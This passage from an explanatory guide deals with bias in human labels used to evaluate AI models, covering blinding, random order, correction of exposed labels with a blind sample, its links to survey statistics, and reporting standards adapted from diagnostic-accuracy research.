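When labelers see the model's evidence but not its verdict, the model's selection of evidence can still influence their labels. A separate search tool would reduce that influence, provided it doesn't miss the same evidence as the model. Reading the evidence also takes time. A developer who relies on this design should have labelers judge a random share of items without help, and check whether the model agrees more often with the assisted labels than with the unassisted ones.

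### Hidden names and random order

When raters choose between two outputs, software can remove the models' names, shuffle the outputs and hide any AI judge's choice. It should also remove sentences in which a model names itself or its maker.

A model's name can affect how people work with it as well as how they rate it. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who had read a name and description that exaggerated their model's abilities gave it more orders and collaborated less when inventing acronyms. Their submissions were about twice as close to the model's own wording as those of people who had read an unflattering description. The two groups also used different models on average, because only a weaker model can be oversold, so the description may not explain the whole difference. Still, if raters talk with a model before judging it, studies need to hide its name from the start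 of the conversation.

Showing answers in random order protects averages better than individual labels. Suppose two chatbots are equally good and raters choose whichever answer comes first 55% of the time. A chatbot whose answer always came first would win 55% of comparisons, and random order would bring that back to 50%. Some raters would still choose an answer because of its position, so the individual labels would remain noisy.

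This design is cheap but leaves the most bias, because raters may recognise a model's style and a well-written wrong answer can still persuade them.

### Exposed labels with a blind sample

Large projects often can't afford to label everything blind, or need exposed labels for training anyway. They can collect exposed labels for every item and add blind labels for a random sample. They can then use the difference between the two kinds of label on that sample to correct the score for the whole dataset.

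Suppose a project has 4,000 exposed labels, and the model agrees with 81.8% of them. The developer draws another 400 items at random and collects both an exposed and a blind label for each. On these 400, the model agrees with 83.0% of the exposed labels and 75.5% of the blind ones, a difference of 7.5 points. Subtracting this difference from 81.8% gives an estimated 74.3% agreement with blind labels.

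The blind labels alone would have given an estimate of 75.5%. But the model also scored slightly higher than usual on the exposed labels for those 400 items, which suggests the sample happened to be a little easy. Using the larger dataset corrects for this.

For each paired item i, let bᵢ be 1 if the blind label agrees with the model and 0 if it doesn't, and let eᵢ be the same for the exposed label. With N exposed labels in the main dataset and n paired items, the estimate is:

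estimated A0 = (agreement with the N exposed labels) + (average of bᵢ − eᵢ over the n paired items)

The first term averages A1, the agreement with exposed labels, and the second averages A0 − A1, so their sum averages A0. This holds whether raters copy evenly across items or mostly on hard ones. The paired items must be a random sample of the same kind of data, and raters must see the same interface when they give the exposed labels.

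Because the two sets of items are separate, their variances add:

variance = Var(e) / N + Var(b − e) / n

In the worked example with λ at 0.3, Var(e) is 0.818 × 0.182, or 0.149. If the two labels for an item differ only because of copying, b − e is −1 on 7.8% of items and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.078 × 0.922, or 0.072. The standard error of the mixed design is then √(0.149/4,000 + 0.072/400), or about 0.015. With 400 blind labels alone, it is √(0.74 × 0.26/400), or 0.022. A developer using only blind labels would need about 890 of them to match the mixed design.

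That advantage depends on the same person giving both labels and never changing an answer for any other reason. If two different people label each item, their ordinary disagreements make b − e vary much more.

| Source of the two labels for each paired item | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, who changes an answer only by copying | 0.015 | 0.014 |
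| Two different people | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 400 blind labels and no exposed ones | 0.022 | – |

With different people, the simple correction is slightly worse than ignoring the exposed labels. The tuned correction avoids this by giving the exposed labels less weight:

estimated A0 = (blind agreement in the sample) + β × (exposed agreement in the main dataset − exposed agreement in the sample)

Setting β to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the blind labels. The best value in this example is about 0.8 for the same person and 0.4 for different people.

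Having the same people label the items in two sessions some weeks apart, as in the knee X-ray study, is safer than having them lock a blind answer and then see the model's. People who commit to an answer first often copy less. If λ is 0.3 in the main dataset but only 0.1 on paired items collected that way, the correction will be 2.6 points instead of 7.8, and the estimate will be 79.2% instead of 74%. With two sessions, raters will change some answers for reasons unrelated to the model, so the standard error of the simple correction will probably fall between 0.015 and 0.023.

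### The older statistics behind the correction

Survey researchers have used this approach, called *two-phase sampling*, for decades. They take a cheap measurement of many people, then an expensive one of a small random subsample. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a recent machine learning method, uses human labels for a small part of a large dataset to correct a model's predictions for the dataset. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that PPI's basic formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the tuned version also matches an older formula. In the mixed design, the exposed labels take the place of the cheap measurement or the predictions. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a related method for regressions that use machine-made labels.

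In the older literature, Mozer also warns against applying a single average correction to groups whose errors differ, because the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows. Comparisons between models carry this risk. In the earlier example, copying turned the exposed model's 3.2-point deficit against its rival into a false lead of 6.6 points. Subtracting the same number from both scores would leave that lead unchanged, so each model needs its own correction.

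The same 400 blind labels can supply both corrections. Even if the same person gives both labels, the rival's estimated lead of 3.2 points would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The sample is large enough to show that the first model's apparent lead is false, but not to confirm which model is better.

The blind labels also should not be used to train the model they will later test. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) examines the dependence that arises when some of the same data are used both to train a predictor and to correct it.

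*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* corrects labels with the formula (A − δ) / (1 − δ) instead of the average difference. A is the share of votes for the category the software proposed, and δ is the assumed bias. This is the copying model solved for blind agreement. Once δ is known, the correction needs no blind labels, which saves time because labelling without proposals took significantly longer. But a δ from one dataset may be wrong for another. In the earlier example with easy and hard items, exposed agreement was 86.8%. Correcting it with a δ of 0.3 borrowed from another dataset would give 81%, but blind agreement was 76.4%.

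The mixed design estimates agreement with blind raters, so their mistakes still affect the result. If experts who were always right supplied the 400 blind labels, the design would estimate the model's true accuracy of 80%, with a standard error of 0.019, or 0.017 with tuning. The exposed labels would add little precision, since the expert labels alone would give a standard error of 0.020.

Rare categories also need larger samples. Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise verifying enough people with and without the disease, and note that no formula exists for the sample size. If a tenth of messages are abusive, a random sample of 400 will include only about 40 abusive ones, and a sensitivity calculated from them would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

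With the tuned correction, the mixed design in the example is at most as precise as about 940 blind labels, so its 4,400 exposed labels add no more precision than about 540 extra blind ones would. For scoring the model alone, exposed labels are worth buying only if each costs less than about an eighth as much as a blind label. In the New York experiment, suggestions did not save annotators any time. The mixed design therefore makes most sense when the developer already has the exposed labels or needs them for training.

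### What to report about feedback data

Readers can judge a dataset only if its creators describe how they collected it. Medical reviewers assess studies of diagnostic tests with a tool called QUADAS-2. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* includes two questions about the reference standard itself, which cover whether it is likely to classify patients correctly and whether the people applying it knew the index test's result. Other questions cover timing and which patients received the standard. No question on the form deals separately with a standard that includes the index test.

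A newer version, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026, and the University of Bristol recommends it for current reviews. Reviewers now judge the risk of bias for each estimate rather than for the whole study, and they compare the study with an ideal trial. Judging each estimate suits feedback data because the same labels can overstate the quality of the model that raters saw, understate the quality of a better rival, and be harmless for a third use. For comparisons between two tests, *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes an extension, QUADAS-C, with questions about random allocation and blinding between the tests.

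STARD-AI, the reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies of medical AI, requires authors to disclose what the annotators knew but doesn't require them to keep the annotators blind. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or changed 18 items in the 2015 checklist after consulting more than 240 people. One item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers who annotated the data, with what experience and in what setting. Another covers whether the people applying the reference standard had the index test's results. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that maps its methods to the checklist, this blinding item isn't among the four older items that changed.

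The next table adapts these questions to human feedback.

| Medical question | What the creators of a feedback dataset should report |
|---|---|
| Is the standard likely to be correct? | Who the raters were, how long they had, and how they did on items with known answers |
| Did the assessors know the index test's result? | Everything on the rater's screen, including suggestions, scores and model names, and whether it appeared before or after the rater answered |
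| Does the standard include the index test? | Which models supplied drafts, suggestions or evidence, and how many labels match them exactly |
| How much time separated the test and the standard? | When raters wrote the labels, when the model wrote its answers, and whether the raters had worked with that model before |
| Did every case receive the standard? | How the developer chose items for labelling or rechecking, and each item's chance of selection |
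| Did every case receive the same standard? | Whether flagged and unflagged items went to the same raters through the same interface |
| What happened to unclear results? | How the developer counted ties, skipped items and answers of "can't tell" |

Creators should also report how many items have blind labels, and the model's agreement with both kinds of label on those items.

The rules for scoring ties and unsure answers, in the last row of the table, can affect a score even without contamination. Jain and colleagues counted a tied vote as "inaccurate" and a rater's "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. Both rules are reasonable, but different ones would have changed the accuracy they reported for the crowd.

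### Which design fits each task

The choice of design depends on whether a rater can do the task without the model's output.

| The rater's task | Strongest design that usually fits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Label an item, with the model's label suggested | No suggestions on test items, and a blind random sample of the rest | Raters' own mistakes, and habits learned from earlier suggestions |
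| Judge whether a model's answer is correct | Automatic tests or a key written first, or else the rater solves the problem first | Incomplete keys, and questions that raters can't solve |
| Choose between two outputs | Hidden names, random order and no AI judge's verdict | The outputs' power to persuade |
| Edit a model's draft into a reference answer | New answers written from scratch for testing, with edited drafts kept for training | Good answers that use different wording from the reference |
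| Check an AI judge's score | The rater's own score, locked before the judge's appears | Answers that fool both the rater and the judge |

No study design can fully keep the model from influencing the labels when raters compare two outputs to determine which is better, rather than which one people prefer, because raters have to read the outputs, and the outputs can mislead them. Giving raters more time and access to sources would help. For advice, the developer could also ask people later whether it worked, though those who enjoyed an answer may remember the results as better than they were.

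Blind labels also fail when the model is better than every available rater. The raters' mistakes lower its score, and showing them its answers would raise the score without making the test fair. Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest that when a new medical test may outperform the reference standard, researchers may have to study its effect on patients' outcomes instead of its accuracy. A developer could similarly give the model to a random half of the people doing a job and compare their results with those of the other half. This would measure how useful the model is but not how often its answers are right, and some work, such as a long historical analysis, has no later outcome to compare.
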